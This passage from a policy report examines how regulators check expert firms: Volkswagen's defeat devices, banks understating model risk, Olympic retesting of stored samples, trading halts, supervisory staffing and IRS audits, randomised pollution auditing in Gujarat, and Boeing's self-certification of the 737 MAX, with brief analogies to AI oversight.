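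The team finished testing in May 2013 and presented the data at the end of March 2014. CARB and the EPA then asked Volkswagen to explain the difference. Volkswagen's staff replied with data and presentations that blamed innocent technical faults, and in December 2014 the company announced a voluntary recall. CARB tested the updated cars and still found too much NOx. The regulators asked increasingly specific questions and finally refused to certify the 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the software on 3 September 2015, 17 months after the team presented its results.

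The portable equipment made up for the regulators' lack of skill in finding the excess emissions, but not in explaining them. Volkswagen could invent technical excuses faster than CARB could refute them. The threat to withhold certification removed this advantage, because Volkswagen could not sell its new diesels while the argument continued.

The US penalties and settlements came to about $20 billion. Carder and colleagues note that in 1974 Volkswagen paid $120,000 to settle an EPA case over earlier defeat devices (equipment that turns emission controls down outside the test).

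Regulators also stopped relying on a test that carmakers could prepare for. On 25 September 2015 the EPA told manufacturers that it would start screening cars for defeat devices. Less than six weeks later, on 2 November, CARB (2015) wrote to Volkswagen that the new testing had produced evidence of another defeat device, in larger diesels. Volkswagen then admitted that all its 3-litre diesels sold in the US since 2009 had such a device, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The published test had missed it for six years.

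Road testing soon cast suspicion on other carmakers. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, by Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, reported NOx emissions of 4 to 8 times the limit from 2015 Jeeps in urban and rural driving, and up to about 25 times the limit from Ram 1500 pickups on motorways. Fiat Chrysler, which made both, pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiracy over its diesel emissions. In Europe, the ICCT later reviewed tests of diesels built before road testing became part of EU approval in 2017. It judged emissions "suspicious" in at least 77% of tests and vehicle averages. The ICCT chose its own threshold for suspicion, so the 77% is not a count of proven defeat devices.

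Portable equipment is cheap, but road results vary with the hills, the weather and the driver. The EU therefore at first let new models emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit in road tests. A carmaker can deliberately use up this allowance, so the overseer accepts a less strict test in exchange for one that is harder to recognise.

### Limits that ignore the bank's own model

Banks lend mostly borrowed money, including their customers' deposits. Regulators make them fund the rest with capital, which is shareholders' money and absorbs losses first. A bank with riskier loans needs more capital, so someone has to measure the risk.

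The Basel Committee, through which supervisors from the main economies agree on common standards, first set banks' capital requirements by sorting loans into a few crude categories. In 2004 it agreed to let large banks use their own statistical models instead. The banks knew their borrowers much better than any supervisor did, but they also gained from reporting less risk, because it let them hold less capital. In 2008 governments had to rescue several large banks that had recently reported comfortable levels of capital.

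*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) tested whether banks had used their models to understate risk. Germany introduced the model-based approach in 2007, and banks moved their loans to it in stages because the supervisor had to approve each model. The researchers could therefore compare loans under the two systems at the same time. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain.

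In a working paper from the same project, by Vig (2016) and the same co-authors, actual default rates exceeded the models' predictions by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, or 50 to 100 unexpected defaults for every 10,000 loans. The financial crisis would have made any model look too optimistic, but loans made under the model-based approach also defaulted more often than the others, even though the banks reported them as safer. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk.

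Evidence from trading supports the same conclusion. Banks report value-at-risk, the daily loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an honest and accurate bank should average about 0.63 "exceptions" per quarter, meaning days when it loses more than the reported figure. This holds however risky the bank is, because a riskier bank should report a larger figure. A supervisor can count exceptions without understanding the model that produced the figure.

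*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted exceptions, the days when a bank's trading loss exceeded its own value-at-risk estimate, at large banks in the US, Europe and Canada. The data covered 497 bank-quarters from 2002 to 2013. Banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to the expected number, but the average was only 0.09 before the crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter, an increase of more than double the average. This comparison controlled for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them at once.

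Weak banks might just have had worse models during the crisis. To check this, Begley and colleagues used a regulatory threshold: a bank with five or more exceptions in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank just below the threshold therefore has a strong reason to avoid another exception, while a bank just above it already faces much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. Some of that difference may come from persistently poor models, since banks above the threshold had more exceptions to begin with. The link with low capital is harder to attribute to chance.

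The automatic penalty is weak. Under the rules that Begley and colleagues studied, a bank's capital requirement was its reported figure, scaled to a ten-day period, times a multiplier. The multiplier started at 3 and rose to 4 for ten or more exceptions in a year. Suppose the honest figure is 100, which requires capital of 300. If the bank reports 75, it needs only 225. With normally distributed gains and losses, it should have about ten exceptions a year instead of two or three, enough to raise the multiplier to 4. But 4 × 75 is 300, so the heaviest automatic penalty only restores the honest requirement, after the bank has held less capital than that for months. Unless supervisors add penalties of their own, F in the deterrence condition is close to zero.

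A harsher multiplier would also punish bad luck, because the number of days on which losses exceed a bank's reported figure does not show whether the bank understated its risk or had an unlucky year. When JP Morgan had enough of these days to raise its multiplier, bankers argued that they were "a fact of life" in markets that US tariffs had made volatile, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*.

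The Basel Committee's main answer, agreed in 2017, was the output floor. A bank may still use its own models to calculate its risk-weighted assets, a total in which each loan counts at a percentage that reflects its risk. But the result cannot fall below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. If a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard formula and must hold capital worth 10% of the total, the floor means it must hold at least €7.25 billion, however low its own models put the risk.

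| Total from the bank's model | Capital without the floor | Capital with the floor |
|---|---|---|
| €85 billion | €8.5 billion | €8.5 billion |
| €70 billion | €7 billion | €7.25 billion |
| €50 billion | €5 billion | €7.25 billion |

Once the model's total drops below €72.5 billion, the bank saves nothing by reporting still less risk. To calculate this floor, the supervisor needs only the facts that go into the standard formula, such as the type of loan and the value of the collateral. A bank can still understate its risk and save up to 27.5% relative to the standard formula.

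According to Basel Committee figures in *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, the floor will limit almost a quarter of banks by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021. A later estimate, in *Basel III reforms expected to lift large bank capital requirements by 2.1%*, is that the whole reform package will raise minimum capital at 84 large banks by an average of 2.1%. That average rise is small, but banks with unusually optimistic models will face a much larger one.

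Governments have been slow to adopt the floor. The original start date was 2022, with five years to phase it in. Countries have since diverged:

- **EU:** The floor has applied since January 2025. It began at 50% and will reach 72.5% in 2030, with some concessions lasting longer.
- **UK:** The final rules start in January 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026), and the floor will reach its full level by 2030, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025).
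- **Japan:** Large banks began phasing in the floor in 2024.
- **Canada:** The floor started in 2023, but in February 2025 the regulator stopped raising it at 67.5% until further notice.
- **US:** Regulators proposed a new set of capital rules on 19 March 2026, as a blog at Columbia Law School reports. A 2010 law already stops large banks from using models to go below the requirement under the general US formula.

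A floor requires little technical skill to operate, but each government worries that its banks will lose business if it acts first. The UK delayed its rules to see what the US would do, according to JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026*.

The main objection is that a crude limit treats safe and risky assets alike. Suppose the standard formula counts two groups of mortgages at 35% of their value, while a bank's model correctly counts one group at 10% and the other at 30%. If the floor determines the bank's capital requirement, both groups require the same capital. The bank then has a reason to sell the safer mortgages and keep the riskier ones, which pay more interest. It could end up with more risk than before while meeting every requirement.

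Critics of an earlier Basel reform made a similar argument about operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, mistakes and lawsuits. *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016) accepted that most banks saw serious problems in the existing models but called replacing them with a formula "a material step backward". It argued that low-risk and high-risk banks could face similar requirements for years. *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (2016) warned that the formula would encourage risk-taking, and proposed keeping internal models but standardising how banks built them. A supervisor would still need considerable skill to check that banks followed the standard.

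In their review *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simple measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk, combined with strong capital requirements. The leverage ratio is even cruder than the output floor, so it gives banks more reason to replace safe assets with risky ones. Using a crude limit alongside a risk-based one seems sensible, because the crude limit will constrain a bank that understates its risks, and the risk-based limit will usually constrain one that buys too many risky assets.

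### Testing old samples with new methods

Drug testers in sport face people who know which drugs the current tests can find. At the 2008 Beijing and 2012 London Olympics, laboratories could detect some steroids for only a short time after the last dose, so an athlete who stopped early enough would probably pass.

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) had been freezing samples since 2004 so that it could retest them. It had eight years to bring a case, and in 2015 the world anti-doping code extended this to ten. Meanwhile, chemists found that several steroids leave breakdown products that stay in the body much longer than those the older tests detected. A laboratory could thaw a sample, search it for these substances and catch an athlete who had taken care to pass the tests used at the time.

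Some of this chemistry came from Moscow's anti-doping laboratory. In 2012 its scientists, including the director, Grigory Rodchenkov, published a way to detect traces of the steroid Turinabol for far longer after use. Rodchenkov later admitted that he was also supplying Russian athletes with steroids at the time. The IOC's retests caught many athletes, several of them Russian, through these long-lasting traces.

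The first retests, in 2009, looked for CERA, a drug that makes the body produce more red blood cells. The IOC retested 948 samples from Beijing and disqualified five athletes, including Rashid Ramzi, who had won the men's 1,500 metres. Later retests for steroids caught many more. In all, retests of the Beijing samples caught more than 60 athletes, and they or their relay teams lost over 40 medals. The International Testing Agency, which completed the London retests for the IOC, counted 73 violations and 31 withdrawn medals. Testers had caught about nine athletes during the London Games, so retesting stored samples raised the number of known violations about ninefold.

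These numbers do not measure the share of athletes who doped, because the IOC concentrated its retests on medallists, on sports and countries with a history of doping, and on athletes who might compete at the 2016 Games in Rio de Janeiro. Retests also miss drugs that have no good test yet and athletes who doped in training but gave no sample at the right time.

Storing samples can deter an athlete who expects to care about the result in ten years. But a distant penalty weighs less than an immediate one. Suppose doping brings a benefit worth 100, which the athlete keeps even if caught, and a penalty of 400. An immediate penalty deters if the chance of being caught is above 25%. If the penalty arrives eight years later and the athlete discounts the future by 10% a year, it is equivalent to an immediate penalty of about 187, and the chance of being caught must be above about 54%. An athlete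 who has retired by then may have little left to lose. The athletes caught in the retests could all have known that the IOC was keeping their samples and doped anyway, though nobody knows how many others were deterred.

Retesting also cannot give an honest athlete the moment of winning. In the men's 94 kg weightlifting in London, so many competitors failed retests that the bronze medal went to Tomasz Zieliński of Poland, who had finished ninth and had since failed a drug test himself at the 2016 Games.

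The IOC did prevent some further cheating by retesting samples shortly before Rio, which kept athletes who failed from competing there. Freezers and extra laboratory work cost little compared with an Olympic Games. But retesting also leads to legal disputes years after the event and leaves results provisional for a decade. Each sample contains a limited amount of urine, so testers cannot try every new method on it.

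US authorities likewise used old trading records to pursue spoofing that had happened years earlier. As with urine samples, the overseer had to keep the evidence before knowing what to look for.

### Stopping trade automatically

During the flash crash of May 2010, shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next. They then rose more than 25% in five minutes, according to Berman. No regulator could have worked out the cause in time to help. Exchanges and trading firms had their own rules for pausing, but these took effect at different times and in different ways, which left the market in confusion.

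The SEC soon approved a trial rule that paused trading in a stock if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. About a dozen stocks triggered it in the first few months. But the rule reacted only after an extreme trade had taken place, so a single mistaken order could halt trading in a stock. This happened in June 2010 to the Washington Post Company's stock, the first the rule paused.

A rule called limit-up/limit-down replaced the trial from April 2013. It blocks extreme trades and halts trading only if the pressure on the price persists:

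1. A computer calculates the share's average price over the previous five minutes.
2. It sets a band around that average, usually 5% either way for large companies and 10% for smaller ones. The bands are wider for very cheap shares, and for many shares near the end of the day.
3. Exchanges refuse any trade outside the band.
4. If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the highest bid rises to the top, traders have 15 seconds to move it back.
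5. If they do not, the share's main exchange halts trading for at least five minutes and reopens it with an auction.

For a large company's share with an average price of $100, the band runs from $95 to $105. If someone offers shares at $60, nobody can buy them below $95, and nobody has to decide whether the seller made a mistake, is trying to manipulate the price or has real news. If other traders quickly buy up the cheap shares, trading continues without a halt.

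The rule was severely tested on 24 August 2015, when US prices fell sharply at the opening and it halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like a share. Traders value such a fund from the prices of the shares it holds. Because some of those shares were halted or not yet open, traders could not value the funds and stopped buying them. The funds' prices fell and the rule halted them as well, some of them several times. The halts had spread a problem they were supposed to contain, and exchanges later changed the auctions to make shares less likely to reopen at an extreme price.

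A separate rule halts the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. It stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time without a repeat of the chaos of 2010. That is encouraging, but nobody can tell how prices would have moved without the halts.

Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, studied the US rules that pause trading in single shares, using detailed order data from Nasdaq. Pauses helped traders find a new price, but afterwards prices became more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Traders also changed their behaviour when they expected a pause.

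A badly chosen threshold can increase the selling it is meant to curb. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in its main index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The two thresholds were so close together that, when trading resumed after the first halt, investors rushed to sell before the second. On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that night, after four trading days.

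The machinery can fail too. On 3 June 2024 a software fault produced wrong price bands for some shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Trading halted in about 40 of them, and Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares, worth over $600,000 each, appeared to trade at $185. The exchange cancelled those trades.

A needless halt stops investors from selling or protecting themselves against losses elsewhere. The overseer can reduce such halts by widening the price band, but this lets through a larger number of damaging trades. Stock exchanges can tolerate fairly frequent mistakes because most halts last only minutes and exchanges can cancel the worst trades.

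### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What has to be true | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent measurement | Outsiders can measure the harmful result, and the product cannot recognise the test | Harm that appears only in rare conditions nobody tests |
| A limit outside the firm's model | A simple quantity follows the risk at least roughly | A shift to riskier activities that count the same |
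| Stored evidence | The evidence lasts, and the offender still has something to lose later | Harm that nobody can repair, or a deadline that passes first |
| Automatic halt | A machine can see trouble coming, and a pause stops or reverses the harm | Harm that happens before the threshold, or continues during the pause |

An overseer still needs some expertise to use these remedies, but it can often get it from outside or use it once for many checks. Once the Moscow scientists had published their method for finding the long-lasting traces of Turinabol, other laboratories could use it, so the IOC did not need its own steroid chemists. CARB got its first evidence against Volkswagen from a small university team.

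The overseer also needs power over something the firm wants. Researchers in Europe had measured high diesel emissions on the road before the West Virginia team began its work, but carmakers kept selling the cars. Volkswagen confessed when American regulators refused to certify the next year's models, though the regulators still did not know how its software worked.

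## Do more examiners and better skills change what firms do?

In the deterrence model, more examiners allow more frequent checks, and more skilled ones miss fewer violations. Both should improve firms' behaviour, but this is hard to test because overseers send their staff where they expect trouble. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) found in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* that Federal Reserve supervisors spend two to three times as many hours on poorly rated banks as on highly rated ones. A simple comparison would therefore suggest that supervision makes banks riskier, when in fact riskier banks attract more supervision. Better studies look for differences in oversight that arose for reasons unrelated to the firms' risk.

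### A supervisor that lost its staff

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised US savings banks, which mainly made home loans. The office for Texas, Arkansas and three other states was in Little Rock, Arkansas. In September 1983 it moved to Dallas at a few months' notice, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned rather than move. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, according to *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018). Those two shared almost 500 savings banks, while the normal maximum later became three per supervisor.

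The office moved for reasons unrelated to the condition of the savings banks. Texas politicians had wanted it since the 1950s, Arkansas had lost influence in Congress, and Dallas had a better airport. The move also didn't change the rules, so Kandrac and Schlusche could compare federally chartered savings banks in the district with others across the country that were subject to the same rules.

Examinations per savings bank fell by 28%. The drop in oversight was larger than that, because many of the remaining examinations lasted part of a day instead of several days. The district's savings banks moved into commercial property and construction loans, which Congress had recently made easier for them. By the end of 1985, the share of their assets in these riskier investments had risen by over 7 percentage points more than at savings banks elsewhere. They also grew 15% to 21% faster. Their reported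 capital ratios improved slightly, but only through accounting devices. Without those, capital fell by about 1% of assets relative to other districts, when the average savings bank reported only about 3.5%.

In early 1986 the other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Examinations more than tripled from the 1985 number, staff sent over 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department, and the extra risk-taking stopped growing.

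Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision led to about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. This estimate is rougher than their other results. They used failures in other districts to calculate that the added risk raised the chance of failure by about 5 percentage points. For the district's 170 or so federally chartered savings banks, that would mean eight or nine failures, at a cost of about $1.9 billion. The estimate of 24 assumes that state-chartered savings banks reacted in the same way. Even the lower figure is far more than the saving on staff. If each of the 37 staff who resigned had cost $100,000 a year, employing them for two more years would have cost $7.4 million.

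The Texas property boom and the oil slump that followed are unlikely to explain the results, which barely changed without Texas and also held in a comparison of Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, where oil mattered little. Commercial banks in the same district, which had a different supervisor, showed no similar shift. This is strong evidence that supervision restrained the savings banks, but it comes from a case in which supervision almost disappeared, in an industry with little capital and new freedom to take risks. It cannot show how much adding one person to a staff of 48 would have achieved.

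### Extra attention for the biggest banks in a district

Hirtle and colleagues studied a more ordinary difference in how much attention supervisors give banks. The Federal Reserve supervises banks through twelve districts, whose boundaries have not changed since 1913. A bank that ranks fourth by size in a district with few large banks might rank only tenth in another. Supervisors' time records for 2006 to 2014 showed that the five or so largest banks in each district received at least twice the hours that their size, complexity and riskiness would predict.

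The researchers matched each top-ranked bank with two similar banks that ranked lower in other districts, and compared their results from 1991 to 2014. The top-ranked banks' share of bad loans was about 25% lower, although this result was only weakly significant. Their earnings were about 40% less volatile. They grew just as fast and made similar profits. Their advantage was greatest in downturns, when bank failures do the most damage.

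A high local rank may bring other advantages, such as loyal customers, and the matching may not fully account for them. The study also excludes the very largest US banks, since no lower-ranked bank was similar enough to compare with them. This exclusion matters for AI, where the firms to oversee are few and unusually large and complex. The records include supervisors' hours but not how good they were or what they did. The study therefore supports more attention from supervisors, but it does not test whether ten experts would have done better than twenty generalists.

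### What an extra dollar of auditing brings in

The results of tax audits are easier to count. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023) combined IRS staff time records with the agency's internal accounts to calculate what in-person audits of individuals cost and raised. An audit of someone in the bottom half of incomes took 28 hours on average and cost $5,218, including overheads. An audit of someone in the top 0.1% took 65 hours and cost $15,170. The richer taxpayers owed so much more that their audits still raised $6.29 per dollar spent, compared with $0.96 for the bottom half.

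An additional audit might raise less revenue than the average one if the IRS already chooses the best cases. The researchers tested this using a 40% fall in audit rates between the 2010 and 2014 tax years. If the IRS had dropped its least productive audits, revenue per hour from the rest should have risen. It stayed level, which suggests that the lost audits, if restored, would each raise about as much as before. They would also cost less than the average audit, because about 27% of the total cost is fixed.

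The researchers then used audits of randomly selected taxpayers to measure later behaviour. Audited taxpayers paid more tax for at least the next 14 years. In present value, these additional payments were worth 3.2 times what the audit itself had raised. The table combines the two effects. The $3 in the middle row is a rough figure worked back from the total.

| Income of the person audited | Immediate revenue from an extra dollar | Including later years |
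|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $1.31 | just over $5 |
| 90th to 99th percentile | about $3 | nearly $13 |
| Top 0.1% | $8.62 | about $36, if the later effect is the same |

The $36 depends on an assumption, because there were too few random audits of the top 1% to measure the later effect precisely. The study also leaves out companies and doesn't count people who pay more after hearing about other people's audits. It supports a return to the audit rates of 2010. Auditing far more than that might bring in less per dollar, since the IRS would eventually run out of good cases or good auditors.

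### Pay and the revolving door

Good auditors are hard to keep on government pay. In Boning and colleagues' data, the staff who audited the top 0.1% earned an average of $46 an hour, or about $96,000 a year full-time. In 2025, the largest US law firms paid new graduates $225,000. The figures cover different professions and years, but rich taxpayers hire advisers from such firms. AI safety institutes have a similar problem competing with AI developers for staff.

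Paying auditors more would probably be worth the money for the most valuable audits. Auditing someone in the top 0.1% cost $15,170, of which only $2,948 was pay for the hours spent on the audit. If that pay doubled and auditors found nothing more, the immediate return would fall from $6.29 to about $5.27 per dollar spent. Doubling every cost would still leave a return of over $3. The civil service pay scale is usually the obstacle to higher pay, but Congress has let the SEC exceed it since 2002.

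Low pay also leads to the "revolving door", in which regulators' staff leave to work for the industry or its lawyers. Staff could go easy on firms they hope to join, as many people fear, or an SEC lawyer could try to impress a future employer by winning difficult cases. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) tested both ideas in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, using the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About a third of the lawyers left for private law firms, according to The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*.

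The study measured toughness by outcomes such as whether the SEC sued the chief executive as well as the company. On average, it found no sign that lawyers who left for private firms had been softer, and on some measures they had been tougher. This is reassuring about the cases the SEC brought, but we can learn little from it about those it never brought, and quietly dropping an investigation would be the easiest favour to do for a future employer. Trial lawyers may also differ from examiners, who have fewer public victories to show off. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) still considered the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

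Former staff can also weaken oversight. When the SEC questions a company's accounts by letter, companies that use former SEC employees to reply tend to negotiate more and correct less than similar companies. So the revolving door may motivate staff while they work for the overseer but later help the firms it oversees.

### How quickly capacity can disappear

The IRS has recently had both a hiring surge and a sharp fall in staff. TIGTA's *Status of the IRS's Workforce as of January 2026* (2026), a report by the Treasury inspector general who audits the IRS, counts 31,273 departures in the year to January 2026. Most left through resignation and retirement schemes the government offered to shrink its workforce. After some rehiring, the IRS had 28% fewer staff and had lost about a third of its revenue agents, who do the more complex audits. Roughly 8,600 of those who left had worked there for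 21 years or more, according to The Washington Times (2026).

The IRS then took some of its remaining specialists away from their usual work. In February 2026 it moved 1,173 employees, more than half of them in senior grades, to taxpayer services, mostly to answer the public's questions.

The next table uses the inspector general's figures, as reported in Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026). US fiscal years end on 30 September.

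| Fiscal year | Audit and collection staff at year end | Audits started, income over $400,000 | Partnership audits started | Revenue from audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20,098 | 35,000 | 6,709 | $7.1 billion |
| 2024 | 27,217 | 58,000 | 2,285 | $10.0 billion |
| 2025 | 19,612 | 43,000 | 1,589 | $6.5 billion |

By 10 January 2026 the number of audit and collection staff had fallen further, to 17,517. The division that audits small businesses and the self-employed stopped opening new audits in March 2025 because it did not know what staff it would have. Across all incomes, the IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals in 2025 than in 2024, and the inspector general attributes part of the drop to staff losses.

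Total IRS enforcement revenue fell by only 5% in 2025, to $93.8 billion, and Treasury officials cite a 12% rise early in fiscal 2026, according to Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. But 87% of the 2025 revenue came from collecting debts the IRS already knew about, partly because it had resumed sending automatic reminder letters. Audits can take years, so revenue may hold up for some time after an agency stops finding new violations.

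The SEC's losses were smaller. It lost about 18% of its staff in fiscal 2025, and the division that oversees investment funds lost 24%, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Division Overseeing Private Credit Firms Lost 24% of Staff* (2026). In interviews for GAO's *Securities And Exchange Commission* (2026), 33 of 61 employees said departing colleagues had unique knowledge or expertise.

The effect on the SEC's cases is harder to measure. Huffman and Jindra (2026), in *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity*, report a continued slowdown in enforcement. But the SEC also got a new chair in 2025, and an agency may bring fewer cases because its leaders want fewer. Unlike the savings-bank office in 1983, the SEC changed its staffing and policy at about the same time, so a count of cases cannot separate their effects.

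### Numbers, skill and continuity

The case for adding staff is good where an overseer has far too few. The savings banks took more risk when supervisors left and stopped increasing it when 250 others arrived, even though the new supervisors did not know the banks. Boning and colleagues' results suggest that if the IRS restored the audits it has cut, it could recover far more than they would cost.

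Adding examiners helps less when the work requires long training. In fiscal 2024 the IRS increased its audit and collection staff by 35%, yet it started 66% fewer partnership audits. The inspector general blamed a reorganisation, staff moves, training delays and later job cuts. Many of the new staff left before the IRS could benefit much from them.

None of the three main studies isolates the effect of specialist skill. The IRS uses more expensive auditors for the rich and recovers more money from them, but the rich also have more tax to hide. The argument for specialists therefore rests mainly on cases such as spoofing, which investigators missed even though it appeared in their own data.

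The evidence is better for keeping staff who know particular firms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017) summarises research on US bank supervisors that closed local field offices. Banks then borrowed more relative to their capital, and the increase was larger where the closure lengthened the drive between the bank and its supervisor. The researchers think distant supervisors miss information that financial statements don't contain. A closure may also reduce the number of visits, so familiarity is probably only part of the explanation.

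The evidence supports more staff for overseers that have cut back heavily, and steady staffing for all overseers. It neither confirms nor rules out a separate benefit from specialists. An overseer of complex firms would probably do better with a moderate budget guaranteed for several years than with a larger one that might end before its recruits finish training.

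## Can private auditors or the firms themselves do the overseeing?

An overseer that cannot hire or keep enough specialists can let people in the industry do part of the checking. In this arrangement, called delegated oversight, the checkers may be private auditors, industry bodies such as FINRA, or the firm's own employees. Governments delegate because the industry already has the skill and information, and it costs them much less. In 2019 the acting head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to certify aircraft without help from manufacturers' staff.

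Firms usually choose and pay their own auditors, which weakens private oversight. An auditor may lose a client by reporting a violation and gain others by being known as lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every market they knew of. In 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, Congress put the auditors of US public companies under a new oversight board. It did not require companies to change auditors regularly, as three former SEC chairmen wanted, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

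### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996, certain highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution control board. The auditor visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the waste water and the boiler's exhaust. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report. But each plant picked its own auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees on average, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

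The researchers worked with the board and took all 473 plants in their sample from the areas around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
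- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings put the figure at 59%. Auditors had also placed 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the repeat readings put only 19% there. They had apparently invented results that were low enough to pass but not so low that they looked too good.

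Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of r, the share of violations that a check finds.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to repeat checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
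| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

The last row is calculated as if auditors never reported a violation where there was none, so the true shares may be somewhat lower. Even so, r more than doubled without any change in the auditors' skill or equipment. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new one.

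About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower. J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong, gives this as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest audits changed behaviour only where a bad result was likely to bring severe punishment, which fits the way the board treated violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

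The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The best separate evidence is for accuracy pay, which began a year after the rest. The pollution levels that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations at that point, but something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence for repeat checks is weaker. Some auditors had a reading unexpectedly rechecked at a plant under the old system, and their reports from such plants then became more accurate. Higher income alone cannot explain the results, since audit firms that worked under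 both systems had the extra money in both. The effects of random assignment and central payment cannot be separated. Duflo and colleagues doubt that either would do much alone, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee but no rechecks could take the money without doing the work.

The study estimates the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, but describes these numbers as far from definitive. The trial also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started to collude with the auditors they checked. The pollution board's leaders approved random assignment, a fixed fee and expert rechecks in 2012 and put them into effect in 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can influence the choice. Plants pay for the audits again but cannot bargain over the fee.

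### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Gujarat's auditors at least worked for separate firms. The FAA lets an aircraft manufacturer's own employees approve much of the company's work on the agency's behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees itself, and they dealt directly with its engineers. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to Boeing managers. At the time of the 737 MAX inquiries, Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 employees, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45.

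The FAA certified the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) records. The plane had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS used only one of the plane's two sensors at a time. Boeing first designed it to move the horizontal part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, but in 2016 extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated.

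Some FAA test pilots knew about this change, but the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that neither key certification engineers nor the staff who set pilot training requirements knew about it. The staff who set those requirements agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2012 Boeing simulator test, one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the result, but the agency did not hear of it.

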